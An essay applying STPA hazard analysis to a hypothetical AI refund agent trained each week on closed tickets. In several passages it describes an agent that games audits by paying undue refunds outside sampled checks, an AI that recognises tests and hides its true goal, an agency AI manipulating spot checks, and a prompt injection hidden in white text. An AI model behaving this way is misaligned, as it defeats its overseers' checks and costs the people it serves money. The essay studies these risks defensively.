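| Training team | The next version of the agent | Set reward; release version | Evaluation results; share of tickets that stay closed |
| Operations team | The agent in service | Set refund limit; suspend agent | Total refunded each day; number of tickets closed |
| Refund agent | Payments and tickets | Issue refund; close ticket | Order records; payment confirmations; customers' messages |

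Customers are missing from the first column, although they influence the agent a great deal. A customer who reopens a ticket lowers the reward for whatever the agent did and so affects the next version. Leveson and Thomas distinguish this kind of influence from control, which involves deciding on an action in pursuit of a goal and usually some authority over whoever receives it. A pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic control respond but does not control it. By the same reasoning, reopening a ticket is feedback rather than control. The group that poisoned the headphone claims corrupted the feedback that the training team relied on, without ever giving the agent an order.

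Analysts do not need to spend long on such cases. If they mistake a command for feedback, they will not examine it in the third step, but they should find the same problem in the fourth, when they examine how feedback can be missing, late or wrong.

The model is often only one controller among several. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help engineers with hazard analysis. The tool's controllers are the language model, a layer that validates the model's output, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and an engineer on call. One hazard it found was that the tool could email a report before validation errors were resolved. The fault is in the software around the model, so a better language model would not prevent it, and an analysis of the model alone would miss it.

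### Why training needs its own loop

Analysts leave out the training team's row more often than any other. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, only two of which modelled development as well as operation. They think modelling operation alone is normally enough for a conventional system, because its failures in use contain enough information to find their root causes. But when a learned component fails, the cause may lie in the data, the training or the design of the model, and watching the system in use will not fully reveal it.

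Suppose the retailer deleted the first row of its table. The analysts would still find that the agent can issue undue refunds, and could recommend a lower refund limit or a quicker suspension. Both measures restrict how the agent acts on its objective, but the training reward that formed the objective would no longer be in the analysis. Next week's version would have the same tendency, probably a little stronger, and the decision to deploy it would also be outside the analysis.

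With the first row included, the reward becomes a command that the training team sets and the training process acts on, and evaluations return information about the result. The release decision is a separate command, since a team can train a bad version without releasing it to customers. The retailer retrains the agent and makes this decision every week. It may have automated the release so far that nobody feels they are deciding anything, but the drawing must still name who makes the decision.

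Qi and colleagues' own extension, DeepSTPA, adds loops for four stages of development: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. For reinforcement learning, data preparation becomes environment preparation, which includes designing the reward and the simulated situations in which the model practises. DeepSTPA also shows the layers of the model's neural network as parts of the control structure.

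DeepSTPA was tested on an automatic emergency brake for cars, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning decides when to brake. The result was compared with an earlier STPA of such brakes, which had covered a sensor, a controller and the brakes. DeepSTPA added unsafe control actions by the developers, including "Incomplete reward function design", which occurs when a developer forgets a secondary goal that the system should meet. An analyst could then trace a wrong braking signal back through evaluation and training to the person who wrote the reward.

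The comparison is weak evidence. Qi and colleagues rated both methods on six attributes, describing STPA's results as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, but gave no count of hazards found or missed. They also attributed the improvement to the larger diagram, and analyzing a diagram with more commands will almost always find more unsafe ones. They did report DeepSTPA's drawbacks, rating it "high" for time, cost and difficulty and STPA "low".

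The layers seem less useful for the refund agent than the added stages. DeepSTPA lists as an unsafe control action that a layer of the braking model processes the image with too large a window and so extracts too little information. That may well explain a late braking signal, but explanations belong in the fourth step. It is also hard to say who issues the command or in what context it becomes dangerous. With a large language model, developers usually can't even say what a given layer contributes to a decision about a refund.

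PHASE extends the analysis across development without examining the model's internals. Rismani and colleagues draw boundaries around the processes in which people build and use a system, because developers control the data and the design, but the developers they consulted could see and control little of what a model had learned. They applied STPA to three systems: the sepsis warning, the image generators, and an insulin pump in which a reinforcement-learning agent sets the dose. They drew three boundaries for each system, which gave nine control diagrams.

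The insulin case is the most relevant to learned objectives because the reward appears in both of its analyses. In the analysis of the pump in use, the agent and the pump are controllers that can give too much or too little insulin. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions in this analysis and seven general causes, including a badly designed reward function. In the analysis of the agent's design, the developer is the controller, and specifying the reward is one of the developer's control actions.

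So Qi and colleagues overstate their case a little when they write that the original STPA cannot identify errors such as an incomplete reward. It may not list the reward as a control action, but an analyst who asks why the pump gives the wrong dose can still identify the reward as a cause, as Rismani and colleagues did. But the reward is then one of seven causes, in a list with damaged tubes and a broken glucose sensor. Treating it as a control action assigns it to a particular person, who needs feedback to set it well, and requires the analyst to consider each way it could go wrong.

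PHASE has so far shown that people can carry out these steps on AI systems. The lead author did the three analyses, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Students and workshop participants later tried the guideline, which helped to improve it. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues also compared STPA with Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an older method for working out how each part of a system could fail. They concluded that STPA was more structured and took account of hazards arising from how a company organises development. They had no accident records to check the two medical analyses against, because the insulin system was still a research project and the sepsis warning was running in the background without clinicians using it. None of the three systems was an agent like the refund agent.

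PHASE needs one correction before the retailer can use it. In STPA, a controller chooses its commands by a rule called its control algorithm, and Rismani and colleagues give an agent's reward model as an example. This assumes that the agent has learned the reward. The version of the refund agent that refuses undue claims on electronics but pays them on shoes had a correct reward in training and follows a different rule in service. In the box for the agent's control algorithm, the retailer should write that the rule is learned and unknown.

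### Finding missing feedback

Leveson and Thomas check the drawing by working from each controller's responsibilities to the feedback it needs. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs feedback that shows when the aircraft is skidding, such as wheel speed.

The retailer can do the same for the operations team, which can suspend the agent and must do so if it pays undue claims. The team therefore needs to know how many of the paid claims were undue. Its only feedback is the total refunded each day and the number of tickets closed, so it can't tell when to suspend the agent. A total of $4,500 looks the same whether all of it was due or $3,000 of it was not, and the number of closed tickets goes up when the agent pays undue claims.

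The training team is hardly better informed. It sees and rewards the share of tickets that stay closed, so an agent that has learned to keep tickets closed by any means will look like a success. Evaluations could help, but only if they include claims whose right answer somebody has already worked out. Nobody checks paid refunds against the refund policy, so neither team receives that information. The retailer can discover this from the drawing, before it considers what might go wrong.

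### Writing an unsafe control action

The third step goes through the commands one at a time. An unsafe control action has five parts: the source that gives the command, the type of error, the command itself, the context that makes it dangerous, and the hazard it leads to. For example:

- Source: the refund agent
- Type: provides
- Control action: issue refund
- Context: when the refund is not due
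- Linked hazard: H-1

There are four types: the command is missing, present, mistimed (too early, too late or in the wrong order) or, for commands that have a duration, too long or too short. Six control actions and four types make 24 cells, and each cell may hold several entries or none.

| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
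|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team: set reward | Keeps the old reward when the refund policy has changed [H-1, H-2] | Rewards closed tickets when undue refunds and discouraging replies also close them [H-1, H-2] | Corrects the reward after the next version has finished training [H-1, H-2] | N/A |
| Training team: release version | Holds back a corrected version while the one in service pays undue claims [H-1] | Releases a version that pays undue claims, refuses valid ones or reveals data [H-1, H-2, H-3] | Releases a version before testing it on claims with known answers [H-1, H-2] | N/A |
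| Operations team: set refund limit | Sets no limit when the agent can pay without approval [H-1] | Sets a limit so low that valid claims wait over 14 days for approval [H-2] | Lowers the limit after a run of undue refunds has gone out [H-1] | N/A |
| Operations team: suspend agent | Leaves the agent running while it pays undue claims or reveals data [H-1, H-3] | Suspends the agent when no staff are free to handle valid claims [H-2] | Suspends the agent days after undue refunds began [H-1] | Ends the suspension before anyone has corrected the agent [H-1], or keeps it up until valid claims pass 14 days [H-2] |
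| Refund agent: issue refund | Issues no refund when the claim is valid [H-2] | Issues a refund that is not due [H-1] | Refunds a return before the goods have arrived [H-1] | N/A |
| Refund agent: close ticket | Leaves a paid ticket open when open tickets can trigger a second refund [H-1] | Closes a ticket while a valid claim remains unpaid [H-2] | Closes a ticket before the customer has had time to send proof of purchase [H-2] | N/A |

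Five cells are not applicable because the command has no duration. Leveson and Thomas reason the same way about a crew that powers off the brake controller. If the crew leaves it off too long, this counts as a late "power on" command. Likewise, if a refund limit stays in force too long, the team set the new limit too late. The table treats a suspension as a single command with a duration. If the retailer gave its staff a separate "resume" command, both entries in that cell would move to a new row.

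"Issues a refund that is not due" was hard to fit into the adversary model. As an unsafe control action it takes one line, and the team can write it before asking why the agent would do it. The agent may have learned that refunds keep tickets closed, a customer may have hidden an instruction in white text, or the order database may contain the wrong return date. All of these lead to the same unsafe control action, so the team doesn't have to choose between a list of attacks and a list of accidents, or decide whether the retailer counts as its own attacker.

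This works only if the team keeps the cause out of the entry. Leveson and Thomas warn in particular against putting a controller's beliefs into the context, which should describe the true state of affairs. An entry such as "The agent issues a refund when it wrongly believes that the refund is due" would exclude the case the team most needs to include for a learned objective, in which the agent correctly works out that a refund is not due and pays it anyway. The models trained by Mishra and colleagues did something similar when they reached the right number and then chose A.

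Another common mistake is to state an action's result instead of its context. "The agent issues a refund, which costs the retailer money" describes every refund, including the proper ones, so the team can't use it to identify which refunds to prevent. The team also should not delete an entry just because a safeguard already exists. The $100 limit reduces the loss from an undue refund, but the retailer would still prefer that the agent not issue one, and the limit may fail or somebody may raise it. Leveson and Thomas therefore keep such entries in the analysis, which assumes the worst case throughout.

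The "provided" type has finer divisions when a command includes an amount. A refund can be due and still be too large or too small, so a $90 payment on a $60 claim belongs in the same cell as a payment on no claim. Qi and colleagues add divisions for machine learning, in which a command can be wrong, invalid, incomplete or perturbed. Their incomplete reward is an example. These labels may help an analyst remember cases, but they fit within the original four types, which Leveson and Thomas say are provably complete.

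### Cells that change the retailer's plans

Some of the most useful entries concern commands meant to protect people. Suspending the agent, for example, can cause H-2, because valid claims will pass the 14-day mark if 1,000 tickets a day suddenly go to a handful of employees. Someone who thinks only of a hostile agent would make suspension as easy as possible, but the retailer needs staff in reserve before it can rely on it. In the release row, holding back a new version is likewise dangerous when the old one is already paying undue claims.

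For other cells, the retailer has to supply a number. Where a late command needs a time limit, Leveson and Thomas often write "TBD" (to be determined) and the engineers have to fill it in. If the agent pays out $3,000 a day in undue refunds, a team that reviews refunds once a week could lose $21,000 before it acts, while one that meets SC-4 and finds out within a day would lose about $3,000.

The entry for correcting the reward too late has a real example, though its consequences were trivial. When OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured goblins, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The command was right, but it came too late to prevent that model from picking up the habit.

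For some models, it is hard to decide what counts as a control action. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analysed a simulated delivery drone whose neural network turns sensor readings directly into movement. The network has no separate instruction for avoiding a tree. They divided the flight into three phases, treated "obstacle avoidance" as the control action for one phase, and wrote one unsafe control action for each of the four types. They then ran simulated flights to see which ones occurred.

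With a single tree and no wind, the drone got past the tree in all 20 runs. But it also came closer than the researchers' 0.25-metre minimum, which they had defined as a hazard, and the 100% success rate did not reflect this. The success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures they examined mainly to avoidance of the wrong strength. They placed this under the fourth type of unsafe control action, while Leveson and Thomas would put it under the second. The difference did no harm because the analysis included the entry either way.

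They could describe what the drone did wrong without understanding the network, but they admit that they found only correlations between conditions and failures, not a real causal explanation. They planned to penalise flying too close and to train the drone in stronger winds, but did not report whether this worked. They ran the test entirely in simulation. Describing what the refund agent did wrong is easier, because the payment software records every refund as a separate event with an amount and an order number.

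Replies are harder to classify, and the retailer left them out of the table. H-3, the exposure of customers' data, appears only in the rows for releasing and suspending the agent, even though the agent itself would reveal the data in a message. The retailer had treated replies as information that passes to the customer and controls nothing. This was a mistake because, as the queue warning shows, the agent can use a reply to stop a customer from pursuing a valid claim. The team should add "send reply" as a seventh control action, with one entry for replies that reveal someone else's data and another for replies that discourage valid claims.

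The table is also missing a row higher up, for selecting training tickets. The reward in the shoes example was correct, so the team will find nothing wrong in the cell for setting it. The release row does catch the problem, because it covers any version that pays undue claims, whatever the reason. But the agent learned to distinguish shoes from electronics because of which tickets it was trained on, and no command in the table chooses those. DeepSTPA's environment stage and PHASE's boundary around data collection would both have led the team to ask who does. Nobody at the retailer chooses them, because each week's tickets go into training automatically. The team therefore has to create a "select training tickets" command and assign it to someone before it can ask how that person might get it wrong.

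## Tracing causes when the model has learned the wrong objective

The refund team now has a list of commands that would be dangerous in some context, including "the refund agent issues a refund that is not due". In the fourth step of STPA, the team looks for reasons those commands might be given. The third step excludes causes by design, so if STPA can help with learned objectives, it has to do so in the fourth.

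### Where the handbook looks for causes

Leveson and Thomas have analysts ask why a controller would give an unsafe command and why a safe command would have no effect or the wrong effect.

A controller may give an unsafe command because its hardware breaks, another controller gives it a bad order, its control algorithm is flawed, or its process model is false. The control algorithm may have been wrong from the start, programmers may have implemented it badly, or the process may have changed since they wrote it. The process model usually goes wrong because feedback is false, late, missing, or correct but misread. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brake does nothing on landing because its process model wrongly represents the aircraft as stopped. The anti-skid system can briefly bring the measured wheel speed to zero, and the brake controller treats zero wheel speed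 as zero aircraft speed.

An analysis that stops at "false feedback" is incomplete, because nobody can prevent false feedback without knowing where it comes from. A sensor may have lost power, or an engineer may have chosen the wrong thing to measure. When the wheels of a moving aircraft lock, their speed is zero, so an accurate wheel-speed sensor still misleads the controller. The refund team will face the same problem.

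A safe command can also go wrong on the control path, the route from the controller to the process. For example, a wiring error may stop the brake command from arriving. The fault may also be in the controlled process itself, as when the brakes work but the tyres slide on a wet runway. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask at each of these points whether an adversary could cause the same flaw on purpose.

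The STPA Handbook warns most strongly against listing single factors, such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power". This hides how factors combine and turns the analysis back into the older search for parts that might break. The analyst should instead write a scenario, a short account of how several conditions together lead to the unsafe command.

### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Writing scenarios takes imagination, and beginners get stuck. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, criticised STPA for lacking a formal structure and said people applied it ad hoc. The third step later gained a fixed structure of source, type, command and context, and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, tries to give the fourth step one too. The handbook works backwards from an unsafe command to its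 causes, whereas Thomas starts with four abstract scenarios that together cover the whole control loop, then adds detail.

| Where the problem lies | General form | The undue refund |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller gives the command although its input correctly shows the dangerous context | The agent issues a refund although the order record shows that none is due |
| Feedback | The context is real, but the controller's input does not show it | The order record has the wrong return date, so the claim looks valid |
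| Control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The agent issues one refund and a network fault delivers it twice |
| Controlled process | The process does not receive the command but acts as if it had | The payment software refunds any parcel that a courier marks "returned", even an empty box |

The wording changes slightly for commands that are missing, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The 20 unsafe control actions in the retailer's table yield 80 abstract scenarios. The team can write them almost mechanically, and a reviewer can see at once if one is missing.

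The expanded version of *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) has analysts look for solutions as soon as they have the abstract scenarios, before they know the detailed causes. Thomas's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. As it descended, its legs unfolded and shook the sensors in its feet, which briefly signalled a touchdown. The software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander fell. Every part had worked as specified. An analyst who knew nothing about the legs could still have asked why the software might shut down the engines in mid-air, and proposed that it must never do so without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the real software lacked that requirement.

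Thomas lists 14 applications of the procedure, in fields from nuclear power to online software, and reports that every one revealed scenarios people had overlooked. The tally comes from the procedure's inventor and describes the scenarios only in general terms, so readers cannot tell whether any involved a learned objective. Thomas concedes that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

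### From the undue refund to the weekly reward

A wrong date in an order record is an ordinary fault that can be repaired in the usual way. A wrong learned objective belongs in the table's first row, where the agent pays even though the record is correct and nothing has broken.

To explain such a case, Thomas suggests examining the controller's responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, current mode and other inputs. "Responsibilities" include the end states a controller works towards, so the refund team can record "keep tickets closed" as one. Thomas also allows for "adaptive" responsibilities, which a controller develops and changes as needed. The refund agent doesn't quite fit that description, because the retailer's weekly training, not the agent, changes the agent's objective.

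The analysis therefore moves up one control loop to the training team, whose unsafe control action was to reward closed tickets even though undue refunds and discouraging replies also close them. Competent people did this because they believed that a closed ticket means a satisfied customer. Their feedback, the share of tickets that stay closed, was accurate but misleading, like the speed of a locked wheel on a vehicle that is still sliding.

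Only a count of undue refunds would contradict the belief, and neither team gets one. The finished scenario might read:

> The training team rewards tickets that stay closed because it believes that their customers are satisfied. The closing rate rises when the agent pays undue claims, and nobody compares refunds with the refund policy, so nothing contradicts the belief. Training favours a version that pays undue claims. The training team releases it because it has the best closing rate so far, and the operations team leaves it running because closed tickets are its main sign of success too. [H-1, H-2]

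A list of factors ("bad reward", "no audit", "late suspension") would have included most of this but left out the reason it is dangerous, which is that the retailer's two teams could catch each other's mistakes but both rely on closed tickets.

The version of the agent that pays undue claims on shoes has a correct reward, so we trace the cause to the decision to release it. Suppose the training team tests the agent on 200 undue claims from that month's tickets, 196 for electronics and four for shoes. The agent refuses the electronics claims and pays the shoe claims, so it scores 98%, and the team concludes that it has learned the refund policy. If shoes later make up half of all undue claims, the agent will pay that half.

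The team wrote both scenarios without naming an attacker, so that much of the case for STPA holds up.

### A wrong goal as somebody's false belief

Barrett and colleagues go further than anyone else discussed here in writing learned objectives into the fourth step. They provide a table of prompts to help analysts of AI systems look for causes. To keep the table manageable, they limit it to the operation of a single simple loop in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI. They leave out the managers and regulators above the controller, groups of interacting AIs, AIs that act as the controller, and malicious people.

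They enter wrong goals chiefly as errors in the human controller's process model, in three scenarios:

- The controller believes that developers trained the AI to do X, but the reward actually favoured X′, and the tests could not tell the two apart.
- The controller believes that the AI pursues X, but training produced an AI that pursues Y and looked fine in testing.
- The controller believes that testing has established the AI's alignment, but the AI recognised the tests, behaved well in them, and pursues another goal when detection is unlikely.

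For the refund agent, X is "pay what is due", X′ is "keep tickets closed", and Y might be "refuse undue claims on electronics". Three more entries cover a controller who overestimates the AI's abilities, underestimates them, or does not notice that the world has changed since training.

The theory places the error in the human controller's understanding of the system, even though the model has the wrong goal. If the controller could have stopped the system had they known better, the analyst should ask what would have revealed the problem to them. The approach fits less well when the controller knows about the problem and carries on. Barrett and colleagues put that case under the control algorithm. One of their scenarios there describes people who see that they ought to take an AI offline but depend on it too much to do so. A retailer with 1,000 tickets a day and a handful of staff could easily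 end up in that position.

They also consider the AI as the controlled process and give four reasons it might not carry out a command. Their example is an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots to human officers.

In one case the AI understands the agency's purpose better than its supervisors do. They tell it to flag every use of a certain word, but it doesn't, because that would overwhelm the officers with false alarms. In another, it optimises only part of what the agency wanted, and raises flags without the reasoning that officers need to act on them. An AI may also rank its goals differently. The agency's AI learned in training to value privacy highly, so it doesn't raise a flag that would identify someone. Or the AI may have a goal of its own and obey only when obeying doesn't interfere with that goal. The agency's AI decides that one group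 is harmless whatever its members write, and manipulates information so that spot checks don't reveal the missing flags.

In the false alarms, the supervisors' command is the dangerous one, and forcing the AI to obey makes a missed bomb more likely. "The AI must carry out every command" would therefore be a bad constraint, though people may be tempted by it because it is simple.

This is compatible with Barrett and colleagues' statement that they do not attempt to address alignment. Their framework assumes that an AI may have the wrong goal, and they use it to analyze how people might then lose control of the AI. They also say that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every way a loss could occur, and they leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They found the framework straightforward to apply to the intelligence agency example, but they had written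 both.

### Having a place for a goal is not finding it

One row of their table describes an AI with "a different set of goals to those intended by the system designer". The row lists the underlying cause as outer misalignment, their term for a wrong reward, but the description fits a wrongly learned goal equally well. The refund team could fill in this row accurately and still not know whether to change the reward or the training tickets.

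The scenarios for X′ and Y have a similar gap. In both, testing fails to reveal the problem, but neither specifies which test would have revealed it.

Thomas advises analysts who can't explain a controller's decision to ask the experts on the system, and the 2024 tutorial says the answers may come from them rather than from the person doing the STPA. On one real project, this took less than 15 minutes. A typical answer was that the controller falls back on a certain setting in certain conditions and ignores its other inputs. Someone knew this because the controller had been designed that way. Nobody at the retailer designed the agent's rule, so the training team knows what it rewarded and on which tickets, but not what rule the agent learned.

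The gap also appears in work on road vehicles. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* is an article on adapting STPA to the road-vehicle standard for functions that can be unsafe even without a fault. It concludes that STPA is suited to analyzing scenarios but does not guide people in specifying them.

So the refund team needs evidence from elsewhere, and its training records suggest some candidate objectives. The reward is higher on average for an undue refund than for a refusal, so the model may have learned "keep tickets closed". Given the lopsided tickets, it may instead have learned "refuse undue claims on electronics". The team can then write test claims for which the candidate objectives would lead to different decisions.

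| Test claim | If the agent pays only what is due | If it keeps tickets closed | If it refuses undue claims only on electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue, shoes, customer vows to keep writing | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Undue, shoes, customer will not write again | Refuses | Either | Pays |
| Undue, headphones, customer vows to keep writing | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Valid, shoes, customer will not write again | Pays | Either | Pays |

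"Either" means that the candidate goal gives the agent no reason to prefer one answer, because the ticket will stay closed whichever it gives. If the agent pays the angry shoe customer but refuses the angry headphone customer, the team should examine its training tickets. If it pays both, the reward is the more likely cause. Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test when they shuffled the answers to their maths questions.

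A test like this can only distinguish among goals that somebody has thought of, and the agent may have learned a mixture, or something nobody would guess. STPA helped here by directing the team to the reward and the selection of tickets, where they found both candidate goals. But "the goal differs from the intended one" would also have counted as a complete entry under the method, and a hurried team might have stopped at that.

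Barrett and colleagues' choice of loop makes the difficulty worse. Their framework covers only operation, but they consider mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, and tests for deception more appropriate to development. The evidence needed to fill in the row therefore comes from outside the loop that contains it.

### When the model adapts to the checks

Most of the feedback problems in the handbook arise independently of what the controller is trying to find out. Adding a water sensor to a runway, for example, does not change how wet the runway is. An analyst can therefore follow the feedback path and ask at each point what might be late, lost or misleading. The analyst cannot rely on this independence when a model responds to the checks on it.

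Suppose the retailer begins an audit. The agent issues 120 refunds a day, 50 of them undue, and a member of staff checks ten at random, which takes less than an hour. The chance that all ten are due is about 1 in 300, so the audit would almost certainly expose the problem on its first day. Now suppose the auditor always checks the first ten refunds of the day, and the agent pays undue claims only after those. The agent still issues 50 undue refunds a day, but the audit never finds one. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem in their intelligence agency example, where the AI can predict which chats its supervisors will sample and obeys its instructions only in those.

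Ordinary training can produce this behavior even if the refund agent does no planning. Suppose the retailer checks every refund above $50 and none below, and deducts one point from the reward for each undue refund it finds. An undue refund above $50 now earns an average of 0.95 − 1, or −0.05, while refusing still earns 0.60. An undue refund below $50 earns 0.95 as before. With each week's training, the agent will learn to refuse large undue claims and pay small ones, and perhaps to split a $60 claim into two of $30. The audits will show steady improvement. The agent doesn't need to represent the auditor, because the reward already depends on which refunds are checked.

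Leveson and Thomas warn against treating causes as independent, and an analyst who follows their advice could well write a scenario in which the agent behaves differently on the refunds that somebody checks. The analysis becomes harder when the team responds by adding a new check. The team can work out the likely flaws of a new aircraft sensor from how it works and where it sits, but when a model trains against a new check, the check's flaws depend on what the model could learn to do about it. The team therefore has to look, as an attacker would, for the most damaging behaviour that would still pass.

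Barrett and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They write that control may depend on which side can observe, decide and act faster when the controlled process acts adversarially, and that an AI may itself have a model of its controller. They are optimistic mainly because STPA already copes with organisations, where people sometimes deceive their superiors and one chief executive controls thousands of employees who are together far more capable. They admit that deception by AI may differ in speed and scale.

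The comparison with organisations is a good one, but it also supports using adversary models. Companies have long had to deal with employees who know when the auditors are coming. They use surprise inspections and have auditors imagine how they would embezzle the money themselves, which amounts to using an adversary model.

### Two kinds of search

The difference can be put formally. Let *d* stand for the defences that a team has chosen, *A* for the set of attackers that its adversary model allows, and *L(a, d)* for the loss that attacker *a* can cause against those defences. The team looks for the worst attacker,

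max *L(a, d)* over all *a* in *A*,

and then chooses *d* to make this maximum as small as it can.

STPA's third step produces a list instead. Let *u* be a control action, including its type, and *c* a context. The list contains

every pair *(u, c)* for which *u* in context *c* leads to a hazard.

STPA does not model an attacker or maximise anything. Whether a pair of control action and context is on its list of unsafe control actions does not depend on who or what might bring it about. STPA's worst cases concern conditions outside the system, such as a customer who keeps the money, and do not cover everything the model might have learned to do.

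To account for a learned objective, the team can replace the attackers with a set *P* of the policies that training could have produced, given the evidence so far. A policy specifies what the model does in every situation. The team then looks for the maximum of *L(p, d)* over all *p* in *P*. Every informative test makes *P* smaller. If the team has no evidence, *P* contains every policy the agent's permissions allow, and the calculation is the same as for a hostile insider.

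In this example, there are two policies and two audits, and the retailer suspends the agent at the end of any day when an audit finds an undue refund.

| Policy | Auditor checks the first ten refunds | Auditor draws ten at random after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pays all 50 undue claims a day | Loses about $3,000, then suspension | Loses about $3,000, then suspension |
| Pays 50 undue claims a day, but never in the first ten refunds | Loses about $1.1 million a year | Loses about $3,000, then suspension |

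The search for the worst policy shows that the retailer should draw the audit sample after the refunds are paid, when the agent can no longer act on the choice of sample. The STPA list has the same entry for all four cells, "the agent issues a refund that is not due", which is correct but gives no reason to prefer one audit to the other. An analyst could reach the answer in STPA's fourth step, but only by doing the same search.

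Adversary models also depend on STPA, because nobody can maximise a loss without first deciding what counts as one, and STPA's first step is to decide that.

### Constraints that ignore the goal

A defender of STPA might reply that the retailer doesn't need to know what the agent has learned. It can restate the unsafe control action as a requirement that the agent not issue refunds that aren't due. A separate program can enforce this by comparing each refund with the order record before any money leaves. Like the $5,000 daily limit, this program works whatever the agent has learned, but it doesn't block refunds that are due. The lander's missing requirement would likewise have worked even if no one had foreseen that the legs would shake.

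This reply is convincing for the plain undue refund, and the retailer should probably build such a program first. But the program works only if it has information the agent does not control. Suppose the refund policy allows late returns of faulty goods, and the agent records whether goods are faulty. A refund marked "faulty" passes the check and keeps the ticket closed, so training will favour marking goods as faulty. The retailer could have its warehouse inspect the goods instead, though this would cause some delay. The intelligence agency has a similar safeguard, since its supervisors can compare the AI's flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

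Some constraints can't be checked this way. The agent must not discourage customers with valid claims, but no record shows whether a reply was discouraging. A program can block the phrase "back of the queue", but the agent can learn other ways to discourage them, so somebody has to judge the replies. If the retailer gives that job to a second model, it also has to examine what that model has learned.

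Constraints also protect only against the hazards that somebody wrote down. Suppose the agent keeps tickets closed by promising unhappy customers a discount on their next order. It issues no undue refund, leaves no valid claim unpaid and reveals no data, so it satisfies all the retailer's constraints on refunds and data while giving away money. A team that knew the agent was pursuing closed tickets would have more reason than one relying on the constraints alone to ask how else the agent might close them, and might think of discounts in time.

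Barrett and colleagues argue that an analysis that finds no workable way to control a system can at least show the designers that they should not build it. The retailer has the milder option of letting the agent pay the refunds that the order record supports and leaving every refusal to a person.

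## Adding attackers to the analysis

The refund team has so far traced undue refunds to ordinary faults and to training. The agent will also meet people who try to cheat it, such as the customer who hides an instruction in white text and the group that manipulates which tickets stay closed. Their attacks end in the same undue refund, and a separate security team may choose defences that interfere with the refund team's. Researchers have therefore extended STPA to losses that somebody causes on purpose.

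### Losses before attackers

An adversary model begins with the attackers. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) focuses instead on the structure that allowed the system to enter a vulnerable state, which the threat then exploits. The refund system is in this state whenever the payment software will pay any refund of up to $100 that the agent orders. White text exploits that state, and attacks that haven't been invented yet might too.

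This order is practical because the list of possible attackers is long and keeps changing, while the retailer has only three losses. A team may also rank the attackers wrongly, and a defence against a sophisticated attacker doesn't always stop a crude one. If the retailer spends its whole budget on detecting disguised instructions, a customer who lies about a missing parcel may still get $60.

*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) compares the approach to strengthening a castle's walls without worrying about which enemy will come. The comparison also suggests a limit, because a builder who knows nothing about the enemy doesn't know how high to make the walls or whether to guard the well against poison.

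Inside a control loop, it makes little difference whether a failure is accidental or deliberate. Suppose an air-defence crew fires on a friendly aircraft because the crew's display shows an enemy. The display may have lost a signal by accident, or somebody may have faked one. In both cases, the crew has a false process model and gives the same unsafe command. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security, so that security would mean more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

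### What STPA-Sec changes

STPA-Sec, Young and Leveson's extension, keeps the four steps of STPA and changes only the last of them in substance.

In the first step, the analysts list losses as before, but then look for vulnerabilities instead of hazards. Security engineers normally use "vulnerability" for a particular flaw, such as a bug in a web browser. Here it means a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, so the retailer could list H-1, sending an undue refund, as a vulnerability without rewording it.

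The control structure in the second step also stays the same. Attackers, like customers, don't appear in it as controllers. They influence the system through channels the team has already drawn, such as customers' messages and reopened tickets. In the third step, the analysts call the dangerous commands insecure instead of unsafe, but "the refund agent issues a refund that is not due" doesn't change.

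The analysts begin to consider intentional actions in the fourth step. For each condition that could lead to the dangerous command, they ask whether someone could cause it deliberately. Leveson and Thomas have since added this question to their handbook for ordinary STPA, so the two methods now differ mainly in vocabulary and emphasis.

The refund team can now add two scenarios:

> A customer adds white text that says a manager has approved the refund. The agent receives the text through the same channel as the retailer's instructions and obeys it. The order record correctly shows that no refund is due, but the payment software does not consult the record, so the money goes out. [H-1]

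> A group reopens every headphone ticket that the agent refuses and none that it refunds. The training team believes that closed tickets mean satisfied customers, so its reward favours refunds on headphones. Nobody compares refunds with the refund policy, and the training team releases the new version. [H-1]

The headphone scenario is almost the same as the one the team wrote for a reward that went wrong by itself. Without the group, the training team would still hold the same false belief and lack the same information. Under an adversary model, the two cases were very different because only one has an attacker.

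### Where the method gives too little help

Engineers who tried STPA-Sec soon criticised it. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, describes its use on the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. Yu and colleagues summarise the objections: STPA-Sec offers little guidance on finding deliberate causes, leaves out data exchanges that have no direct part in controlling the process, and can't properly cover properties such as confidentiality, which are central to information security.

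The complaint about guidance applies to the refund agent. The team could write the white-text scenario because security specialists already know about prompt injection. An analyst who had never heard of it would look at the arrow for customers' messages, consider how somebody could falsify them, and write only "the customer lies". STPA-Sec would have helped the analyst find the right arrow, but not the prompt injection attack.

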